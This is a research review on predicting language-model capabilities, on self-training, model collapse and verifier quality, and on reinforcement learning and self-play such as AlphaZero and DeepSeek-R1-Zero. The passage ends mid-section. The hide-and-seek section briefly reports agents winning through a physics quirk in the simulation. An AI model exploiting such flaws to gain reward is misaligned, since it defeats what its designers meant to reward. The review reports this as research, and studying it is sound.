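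In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of forecasting from public models, using thousands of models released up to March 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that 98 per cent of models with a given pretraining compute would not exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. The average error across all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute. These checks covered only levels of compute found in both periods, so they are weak evidence about larger models.

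Competition mathematics was the main exception. For 13-billion-parameter models, the estimated boundary rose from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end, as methods improved. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent. A forecast based only on model size would have missed most of the gain in mathematics.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

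Pretraining loss is much easier to forecast than benchmark scores. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined where predictability is lost, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They first measured the probability a model assigns to the right answer among all possible continuations. On the ARC Challenge science test, the logarithm of this probability correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90 per cent of questions. When they measured the probability relative to the listed options only, that proportion fell to about 40 per cent. It fell again when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

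The wrong options cause the trouble, because a model's answer depends on which option has the highest probability. Suppose a larger model improves on the right answer, A, but becomes even more confident in B:

| | A (right) | B | C | D | Loss on A | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.20 | A |
| Larger model | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.92 | B |

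The loss on the right answer has fallen, but the score has dropped from one to zero. Averaging over many questions does not reliably remove this kind of mismatch, because a shift in probability between two wrong options changes the score only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer.

The Brier score complicates the 2023 argument that smoother metrics make sudden abilities disappear, because it is a smoother metric that also depends on the wrong options, and it did not restore the link with compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but for a given probability of the right answer, those of the wrong ones can differ by several orders of magnitude.

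Loss is an unreliable predictor beyond this one mechanism. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy or jumped. The pattern could also vary with small changes in method. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set of experiments but improved steadily in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

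Two studies suggest that forecasts work best when they don't extrapolate far beyond the training runs they are fitted to. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolates substitute measures that track benchmark accuracy. For the later training stages of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, it reports an average normalised error of 0.038 at nearly twice the compute used for the fit. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that trends in loss can hold across a tenfold increase in scale, but that beyond that, small sampling errors grow until estimates from different sets of runs disagree widely.

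Performance on hard questions is particularly difficult to forecast. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) groups questions by how their scores change with scale and bases its forecasts on the predictable groups. Many difficult mathematics questions with scores near zero fall outside those groups, even though a new ability would show up on these questions.

### Warnings during a training run

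Baherwani and colleagues found that random seeds change when an ability appears, and even a perfect forecast for the average model would miss these differences. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict the timing for each run separately, using 30 small networks that learn to continue repeated sequences. The warning sign was the formation of an attention head that marks each token with the one before it. This head forms before the induction head that relies on it.

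When this head's score passed a fixed level, Howe forecast that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps later. The forecast was right in all 10 runs of a wider network and in 9 of 10 runs on a new artificial language, with no false alarms. A rule based on training loss ranked the original 30 runs equally well but typically gave only 50 steps' warning.

Howe then designed a language in which the first head was useful on its own. The alarm went off in all 10 runs where the full ability could not form. Waiting until the model had also begun to copy repeated sequences removed these false alarms. The fixed delay also failed when Howe changed the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. A proportional rule worked better. The ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, so an alarm at step 5,000 would mean the ability should appear at about step 5,950. These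 are small networks with a known circuit, and for most abilities of large models nobody knows which circuit to watch.

### Abilities nobody has thought to test

These methods can only forecast abilities that someone has thought to test. PassUntil needs a way to check answers, fine-tuning needs examples of the task, and observational scaling laws need scores from existing models. Howe also tried a signal that needed no labelled answers. It seemed to warn of grokking 34,200 steps in advance, but in a follow-up test it raised false alarms and responded largely to changes the researcher had made to the training.

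Forecasts of general ability do not predict which new abilities will appear. When Zhang and colleagues reduced their six benchmarks to three axes, only the first rose clearly with compute. A developer might therefore expect the next model to do better on existing tests without knowing what else it will be able to do.

People can also discover an ability by using a model in a new way. Bengio and colleagues note that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A forecast based on the old prompts would have missed that improvement, even if it accurately predicted the effect of scale.

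## When does a model trained on its own outputs improve, stall or collapse?

Whether self-training makes a model better or worse depends largely on the verifier, which selects the outputs that the model learns from.

### One round of self-training

In each round, the model generates answers, a verifier checks them, and the developer trains the next model on the ones that pass. An early example is the Self-Taught Reasoner, described in *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and questions that came with answers but no reasoning. Given a few worked examples, the model wrote out its reasoning for each question and gave an answer. The researchers kept the reasoning whenever the answer was right, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the new model to generate reasoning for the next round.

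On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, this raised accuracy from 37 to 69 per cent. Fine-tuning on the answers alone gave 60 per cent. In this loop the model learns nothing from questions it keeps getting wrong, so for those the researchers gave it the right answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. This raised accuracy to 72.5 per cent, almost the same as a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 30 times as many parameters. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K the gain was smaller, from 3 to 11 per cent.

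The verifier was an answer key, so the model did not have to judge itself. But the key checked only the final answer, and bad reasoning can lead to a right answer by luck. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 30 per cent of questions, always getting those right, and guesses on the rest. With five options, a fifth of the guesses pass, and 68 per cent of the kept examples contain sound reasoning. With two options, half the guesses pass, and the share with sound reasoning drops to 46 per cent. For this reason, Zelikman and colleagues name yes-or-no questions as a weak point of the method.

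### The basic condition

Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that are right. The verifier accepts right answers at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*. The kept set then contains *ap* right answers for every *b*(1 − *p*) wrong ones, and its accuracy is

*ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*))

This is higher than *p* only if *a* is greater than *b*. If *p* = 0.3, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.4, the kept set holds 0.24 right answers for every 0.28 wrong ones, so its accuracy is 0.24/0.52, or 46 per cent. Even this poor verifier, which accepts two in five of the wrong answers, improves the data.

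The effect of repeated rounds is easiest to see in odds. Each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by *a*/*b*, provided that the new model is exactly as accurate as the data it trained on:

| Round | *a*/*b* stays at 2 | *a*/*b* falls from 2 to 1.5, 1.2 and 1.05 | *a*/*b* stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 46% | 46% | 18% |
| 2 | 63% | 56% | 10% |
| 3 | 77% | 61% | 5% |
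| 4 | 87% | 62% | 3% |

The model improves in the first column, stalls in the second and gets steadily worse in the third. The threshold is at *a* = *b*. Crossing it changes little in a single round, but the effect accumulates. Over 20 rounds, a constant ratio of 1.1 would take the model from 30 to 74 per cent, and a ratio of 0.9 would take it down to 5 per cent.

Real training differs from this calculation. The kept answers may be too few to learn from, and retraining may not reproduce their quality. If the model is its own verifier, *a* and *b* change as the model does. The formula also pools all questions. Suppose a model always solves the easy half of a test and never solves the hard half. The answers kept by a perfect verifier are all correct, but the model gains nothing from them because it could already answer those questions. To teach the model something, the verifier has to pick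 out better answers to the same question.

### The minimum starting level

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how well models of different sizes can do this. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers a model keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers. In the example above, it is 16 percentage points. They calculated the gap question by question, so a model could not increase it by keeping more answers to easy questions. Each model produced 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once.

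On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models, including 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, got some answers right, but their gap was zero or negative with nearly every way of judging. For larger models, Song and colleagues also measured the relative gap, which is the gap divided by the room left for improvement. When models explained each judgement before giving a score, the relative gap rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute.

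The minimum starting level is therefore the point where a gradually improving quantity passes zero, and the model need not change abruptly there. This level also depends on the method of judging. The smallest Qwen2 model showed a gap of 3.4 points when it only had to label answers as correct or incorrect and the cut-off was well chosen.

The gap also depends on the task. On small sudoku puzzles, Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters solved at most about 2 per cent and had gaps close to zero. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 9 per cent, and 26 per cent of the answers it kept were right. Without results for sizes in between, we cannot tell how abruptly the ability to judge sudoku solutions appeared. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below 1 point at every size, even though the largest model answered 41 per cent correctly. A model that has not learned a fact is unlikely to recognise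 it among its own guesses.

A later comparison went beyond measuring the gap and trained the models. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from their statements. Google's Gemma 3 models judged each of their own answers several times, and the researchers discarded answers on which the judgements were too divided. Training then made the accepted answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. The models trained on puzzles with two or three people and faced tests with up to eight:

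| Parameters | Accuracy before | After self-training (best of four cut-offs) | After training with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% |

The 4-billion-parameter model improved by 31 per cent of its starting score. The smallest model barely improved with its best cut-off, and its accuracy fell to between 5.6 and 6.5 per cent with the other three cut-offs. It did learn from the answer key, so its main problem was unreliable judging.

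Qi and colleagues infer that a model needs a starting accuracy of about 30 per cent on these puzzles. That figure is rough, because they tested no model between 7.8 and 31 per cent, and they note that other researchers have got self-training to work in models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters. Starting accuracy also seems to be the wrong control quantity. The large Qwen2 model could pick out its better sudoku solutions while solving only 9 per cent of the puzzles. With an answer key and hints, GPT-J went from less than 1 per cent to 32 per cent on two-digit addition in a single round. In both cases, a verifier could tell right answers from wrong ones. But even an answer key helps only if the model gets some answers right, and Zelikman and colleagues found GPT-2 too weak to get started on arithmetic.

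### A program that rewrites itself

A model can also improve the software around it while its weights stay fixed. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program, the improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of some code, scores them and returns the best. They then ran the improver on its own code, and ran the new version on itself in turn. They scored each improver by how well it improved solutions to a test problem, a version of the parity task with some incorrect training labels.

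The average score rose over one to three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 produced a gain of at least 3 per cent. Starting scores would not have predicted this, because the original improver scored higher with GPT-3.5 (65 per cent) than with GPT-4 (61 per cent). GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but wrote code that was too simple or wrong. Some of its changes did little harm to the short solutions but damaged the improver, which then had to carry out the next round.

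One of the improvers that GPT-4 produced also did better than the original on five new problems. On random logic formulas, for example, it scored 75 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the original.

The same kind of program scored all three models' work, so a good verifier is not enough if a model rarely produces anything better than what it started with. An early version of the scoring code could report an accuracy above 1,000 per cent when a program returned its predictions in an unexpected format. The experiment cannot locate a threshold, because it covered only three models, which differ in more than size. It is also much narrower than the research feedback loop, in which the model itself changes.

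### Why gains level off

Song and colleagues also repeated the self-training loop on Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. The models became more likely to solve a problem when given a few attempts but less likely when given many, which suggests they were losing rare correct answers that the verifier had failed to recognise.

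Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this levelling off with two equations. They measure ability by uncertainty, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to an answer, so lower is better. *U*ₛ is the uncertainty of the model's ordinary answers and *U*ᵥ that of the answers it selects after judging several:

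d*U*ₛ/d*t* = −α*E*  and  d*U*ᵥ/d*t* = −β*E*,  where *E* = *k*(*U*ₛ − *U*ᵥ) − *b*

Here *b* is a constant, unrelated to the acceptance rate above. *E* drives improvement and weakens as the gap between solver and verifier closes. The constants α and β set how strongly the solver and verifier respond to *E*. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap shrinks exponentially towards its final value at the rate *k*(α − β).

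If *b* is zero, the solver's total gain is the initial gap divided by 1 − β/α. Suppose the verifier starts 10 points ahead of the solver. If the verifier never improves, the solver gains 10 points and stops. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, it improves by 5 points while the solver gains the first 10, then by 2.5 while the solver gains those 5, and so on, until the solver has gained 20 in total. If the verifier improves three-quarters as fast, the solver gains 40.

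The equations therefore contain a threshold at β = α. If the verifier improved as fast as the solver, the gap between them would never close, and if it improved faster, growth would be self-amplifying until uncertainty approached zero. Sun and colleagues assume that the verifier improves more slowly, so they presuppose that gains level off and don't explain why they must.

They fitted the resulting curves to ten epochs of self-training on several small models. For Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the curves accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in uncertainty. Its accuracy on the training problems rose from 30 to 45 per cent on one mathematics set and from 73 to 89 per cent on another. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the gap closed at a rate of 0.244 per epoch, so the distance to its final value halved about every 2.8 epochs.

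A good fit is weak evidence for the mechanism, because many processes that slow down produce similar curves. The verifier's lead also comes partly from how it is defined. The method picks the answer with the lowest uncertainty per token from those that pass the model's own check, so its picks would tend to look better on this measure even if the check were useless.

Accuracy gains also slowed in Qi and colleagues' results. Over three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy rose from 31.0 to 40.7, 43.3 and then 44.1 per cent, so each gain was about 0.3 times the one before. If that continued, accuracy would level off at about 44.5 per cent. These figures are for the best cut-off in each round, and in the third round the other three cut-offs made the model worse.

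But the model could still learn more. When the researchers replaced the third round with training on an answer key, accuracy jumped to 52.6 per cent. Self-training had made the model more likely to solve a puzzle on the first attempt but had hardly changed its chance of solving it within 32 attempts. Qi and colleagues conclude that self-training mostly made the model more confident in solutions it could already find.

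### Too few right answers, and easy problems first

Even a perfect verifier leaves a minimum starting level, because a weak model produces few right answers to learn from. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, work out how this affects repeated rounds. A model with accuracy *x* that attempts *n* questions gets about *nx* right answers, and the error from learning on a limited sample shrinks with the square root of that number. Leaving out some smaller terms, the accuracy that their theory guarantees after one round is

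1 − *c*/√*x*

where *c* is proportional to 1/√*n*. With *c* = 0.3:

| Starting accuracy | Guaranteed after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | none | none | none |
| 20% | 33% | 48% | 57% | 62% |
| 80% | 66% | 63% | 62% | 62% |

The model's guaranteed accuracy rises from round to round only if its starting accuracy is between about 12 and 62 per cent. Within that range, a better model gets more right answers and so learns more in the next round, but the guaranteed gains stop at 62 per cent. Having four times as many questions widens the range to between 2 and 84 per cent, while with 40 per cent fewer, no starting accuracy guarantees improvement. A model that starts outside the range may still improve, but this isn't guaranteed.

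Experiments with an external answer check followed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 different numbers of GSM8K questions per round. With 2,400 questions per round, its accuracy rose from 27.5 to 30.7 per cent after three rounds. With 600, which would give about 165 right answers in the first round, accuracy fell to 23.5 per cent.

The minimum also depends on how hard the task is for the particular model. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters started at 3 per cent on GSM8K and ended slightly lower. On easier mathematics problems, the same model rose from 19 to 36 per cent. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 98 to 97 per cent on the easier problems.

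This suggests getting around the minimum by starting with easy problems, then using the improved model to collect correct answers to harder ones. Zelikman and colleagues saw something similar happen without planning it. When GPT-J learned addition without hints, it generally stayed poor at sums of a given length until it had become good at sums one digit shorter. A graph of its accuracy on long sums alone would have shown a late rise, although the model had been improving steadily on shorter ones.

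In Liu and colleagues' theory, such a curriculum works best when the steps in difficulty are moderate. The order of the levels hardly matters when they are nearly the same, and when they are too far apart, a model that succeeds at one level still falls below the minimum for the next. The curriculum also needs enough data. On a task of finding the shortest route through a network, it began to beat a fixed mixture of difficulties at roughly 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round.

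They also tested Qwen3 on mathematics problems already sorted into easy, medium and hard. For sums with several additions and subtractions, a partly staged curriculum beat the fixed mixture by 17 percentage points, and a fully staged one, with a single level in each round, beat it by 11. For finding the nearest whole-number root, partial staging beat the fixed mixture by up to 2.5 points, but full staging did almost 7 points worse than the mixture.

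A curriculum does not make up for a weak verifier. Without an answer key, Qi and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model reached 44.8 per cent on the knights and knaves puzzles when it trained on easier puzzles first, and 41.1 per cent when it trained on a mixture. With an answer key, it reached 53.3 and 48.8 per cent on the same two schedules.

### Model collapse

If developers train each model on the previous one's outputs without selecting among them, *a* equals *b* and the basic formula predicts no change, but in practice the models deteriorate. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that indiscriminate training on generated content causes irreversible defects, as the rarer parts of the original data disappear.

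A model trained on its own outputs can lose rare words by chance alone. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of the original text, and each new model learns from a sample of 1,000 words generated by the previous one. The chance that the word is missing from the first sample is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. If it is, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so no later model can bring it back. Common words can drift in frequency for much longer before they vanish. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculate that the time until a model forgets a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

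In another example, each model fits a bell curve to *n* numbers and generates *n* new ones for the next model. The spread shrinks towards zero on a timescale of roughly *n* rounds. With 100 numbers and the standard estimate of the variance, each round reduces the average variance by 1 per cent, leaving 37 per cent of its original value after 100 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 500. This kind of collapse has no threshold, since it begins in the first round and larger samples only slow it down.

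The main reply is that developers can keep the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Matthias Gerstgrasser and co-authors, reports that models avoid collapse if generated data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. To see why, suppose a model only has to learn an average, and each round adds as much generated data as there was real data at the start. The second batch is half of the pool, the third is a third and so on, so each new batch's random error affects the average less. The expected squared error grows in proportion to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65 times its value after the first round. If each batch replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to 1 + 1 + 1 + … and after 100 rounds is 100 times its value after the first.

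Keeping real data limits the damage but does not make the model better than one trained on the real data alone. Other guarantees have stricter conditions. For example, the one in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) requires an accurate first model and a high share of clean data in every round.

### How good the verifier must be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, ask whether selection can prevent collapse without any real data. They analyse a simple classifier that chooses between two labels and trains on unlimited generated data. In the notation above, the new classifier is always right if the old one's error rate, 1 − *p*, is below *a*/(*a* + *b*), and always wrong if it is above. The error rate is below this threshold exactly when more than half of the kept labels are right. With unlimited data, the classifier learns the majority labelling, however narrow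 the majority.

This condition is much stricter than *a* > *b*. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.4, the old classifier has to be right more than a third of the time. If it is right 30 per cent of the time, selection raises the share of correct labels to 46 per cent, but the new classifier still gets everything wrong. If it is right 34 per cent of the time, 51 per cent of the kept labels are correct and the new classifier is perfect. The jump is exact only with infinite data, just as the magnet's is exact only in an infinite limit.

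Feng and colleagues then trained a small network to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. It came within 1 per cent of the right values for 20 per cent of matrices. At least one of its 50 leading candidates was that close for 60 per cent of matrices, but its top-ranked candidate was that close for only 19 per cent.

New networks were trained on an older network's answers, filtered by a verifier that accepted every right answer and a fraction *b* of the wrong ones. Without selection (*b* = 1), the new network did worse than the old one, even with 50 times as much training data. With perfect selection (*b* = 0), accuracy almost doubled. Between these extremes, accuracy rose steadily as *b* fell, and the new network overtook the old one when *b* was about 0.54.

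Neither condition predicts that value. The basic condition would allow any *b* below 1, and the two-label theory would require *b* below 0.25. At 0.54, only about 32 per cent of the kept answers were right. This was enough, probably because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, whereas with two labels all the wrong answers to a question are the same.

More data can also make a mediocre verifier's mistakes matter more. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, training on about 10,000 selected examples worked better than training on more. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds a similar trade-off in linear regression, where the short-term benefit of selection depends on the amount of generated data and the verifier's bias and strictness.

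A stronger model is not always a better verifier. Song and colleagues found that larger verifiers usually widened the gap on mathematics problems. But when Feng and colleagues used models to select news summaries written by Llama 2, selection by Llama 3 worked about as well as choosing at random, although Llama 3 wrote better summaries. Training on the summaries that Llama 2 itself selected produced a model that was better than the original, perhaps because Llama 2 favoured examples that were easy to learn from. It was also selecting from summaries of many articles that had not been in its training data.

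## Do self-play and reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Self-play and reinforcement learning usually score a model by the result of a game or an automatic check of its answer, rather than by the model's own judgment. Researchers have recorded when particular skills appeared during such training, but they disagree about whether language models gain new skills this way or only use old ones more often.

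### When AlphaZero learned chess concepts

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Given a position, its neural network suggests moves and predicts the result. A search program uses these suggestions to look several moves ahead, which produces slightly better play than the network's first choice. The network then trains on the better play, and the cycle repeats.

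In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to test which chess concepts the network represented at each stage. A probe is a simple formula fitted to predict a chess concept, such as whether a player threatens checkmate, from the activity in one layer of the network. If the formula also works on positions it was not fitted to, the concept can be read from that layer.

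In a run of 1 million training steps, probes began to detect many concepts in the network at around step 32,000. One of the most complex was the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gives a position. Probes could barely predict this score before step 16,000. By step 64,000 they accounted for more than 75 per cent of its variation, and they stopped improving at about step 128,000. The network's choice of moves also changed rapidly in this period, and a second run produced much the same results.

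This burst of learning took up about a tenth of the run, but the cumulative amount of training increased eightfold during it. The burst ended soon after a scheduled tenfold cut in the learning rate at step 100,000, which may have contributed to the levelling off. The network's predictions depended mainly on the value of the pieces at first, and on subtler matters such as the king's safety only relatively late.

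Probes detect only correlations, so a network may not use a concept that a probe can find in it. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) therefore also tested whether a version of AlphaZero for the board game Hex could use concepts to win. The network's results on these tests improved about halfway through training. It became able to use one concept, a way of linking pieces called a bridge, about 60 per cent of the way through, after related information had built up inside the network.

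AlphaZero's knowledge of chess was new to the network, which started with random weights. It is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities in language models, because pretraining has already exposed them to a lot of human reasoning.

### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

In self-play, each side's progress changes the problem that the other side has to solve. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, studied this at OpenAI with simulated agents playing hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Nothing rewarded the agents for touching the objects, but they went through six strategies:

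| Strategy | Team | Games played (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From early on |
| Building shelters out of boxes | Hiders | 25 million |
| Climbing into shelters with ramps | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far from the shelter | Hiders | 110 million |
| Riding on top of a box to the shelter | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes first | Hiders | After 380 million |

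Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. The fifth appeared after another 270 million games and relied on a quirk of the simulation that let agents move a box while standing on it. A long period without new strategies was therefore poor evidence that none remained.

The progression also depended on how much experience each weight update used. With the default batch of 64,000 short stretches of play, the agents learned to lock the ramps after about 132 million games. They needed about as many games with half that batch size, but runs with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. The agents also learned fewer strategies when the playing area was less varied.

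### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested how much reinforcement learning alone could improve a language model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples. They rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answers in the required format, but not for reasoning in any particular way. They called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

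Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 sampled answers to each. The training method, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the answers to the same question with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one answer in 16 is right, and a right answer earns 1 while a wrong one earns 0. The average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the right answer has an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.26. Training makes the right answer much more likely and each wrong answer slightly less likely.

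Over 10,400 training steps, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its answers grew steadily longer. Its use of ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", rose gradually to between five and seven times the starting level. Its use of "wait" changed more abruptly, from almost none at first to occasional use between steps 4,000 and 7,000 and a spike after step 8,000. In one solution, the model broke off its algebra with "Wait, wait", wrote of an "aha moment" and started again from the original equation.

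DeepSeek's researchers took this as a sign that the model had developed a new way of reasoning by itself. But at step 8,200 they had doubled the maximum length of an answer, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they report that accuracy and answer length jumped as a result. The longer limit may also have contributed to the spikes in "wait", which came at about the same time.

### Habits that models already have

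Self-correction also predated reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that was later trained into R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" while checking its work. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it reflected. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found self-reflection in about 0.6 per cent of cases in another pretrained model.

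These habits seem to develop gradually during pretraining. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) followed the OLMo-2 models and found that as pretraining went on, they became better at pointing out errors and then at correcting them. The paper hypothesizes that above a critical level of reflection, later training is likely to turn a model into a good reasoner, but it does not measure that level.

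Experiments on two base models give some support to the idea that a model's existing habits affect how much reinforcement learning improves it. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and co-authors examined why one model improved while the other stalled. They identified four useful habits: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the desired result. After a small amount of fine-tuning on examples of these habits, the weaker model made large gains during reinforcement learning. Because the researchers added the habits themselves, this is evidence that the habits cause the improvement.

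Some dispute that these habits always exist before reinforcement learning. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) notes a report that self-verification emerged during reinforcement learning in trillion-parameter models. That report did not give how often the base model already verified its own work, so training may have amplified an existing habit.

### The dispute over pass@k

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should find the same solutions given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, programming and visual problems by comparing pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them, often within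 tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

A simple example shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256. Suppose a base model solves half the problems on a test 20 per cent of the time and the other half 1 per cent of the time. Training raises the first rate to 80 per cent but lets the second fall to 0.01 per cent:

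| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 40.0% |
| 8 | 45.5% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 73.7% | 50.3% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 51.3% |

Yue and colleagues saw the same trade-off within a single run. As training went on, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 gradually fell. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, likewise found that more questions lost a verified solution than gained one.

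One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by luck. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The comparison could also detect new abilities. A model trained on a stronger model's reasoning, a method called distillation, beat its base model however many attempts they were given.

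The trained model is still the better choice for someone who needs one good answer. The loss matters more for repeated rounds of self-improvement, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only the solutions that a model samples.

ProRL (2025), a project that continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, reported the opposite result, arguing that prolonged training lets models solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) says ProRL's evidence came from tasks on which the base model had done poorly, such as puzzles about shapes made of letters. It adds that large, mixed training sets make it hard to tell how a model found a new solution.

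### Why rewards stay flat and then jump

When all 16 sampled answers to a question are wrong, they all receive zero reward, so none has an advantage and the group provides no training signal. If the model's chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of at least one success in 16 is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶.

The table below applies this formula to training steps with 48 questions each. For the last column, suppose that every group with a success raises the odds of success by 1 per cent:

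| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 16 attempts | Groups with a success, per step | Steps to double the odds at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.08 | 910 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.8 | 91 |
| 1% | 15% | 7 | 10 |
| 5% | 56% | 27 | 3 |

Learning therefore speeds up as the success rate rises. At a success rate of 0.01 per cent, the model succeeds only about once every 13 steps, and a graph of its scores would look flat for hundreds of steps. Once the rate reaches 1 per cent, most of the remaining improvement takes only a few dozen steps. As in the sparse parity experiments, the learning rule stays the same throughout.

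This calculation has no exact threshold, but there is a practical one that depends on how long the developer is willing to wait. More attempts per question would lower that threshold. With 160 attempts, a model with a success rate of 0.1 per cent would have a 15 per cent chance of at least one success, about the same as a model with a success rate of 1 per cent and 16 attempts.

### Getting past zero

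Sun and colleagues lowered the threshold by giving partial credit. Their set of programming tasks, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game in which players design a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles so that no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. In the main experiment, the program had to accept robots whose tape contained a certain sequence of colours.

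The base model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, failed all 12,800 attempts at the test puzzles (128 at each of 100 puzzles), so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. Training that rewarded only complete solutions did not improve the model.

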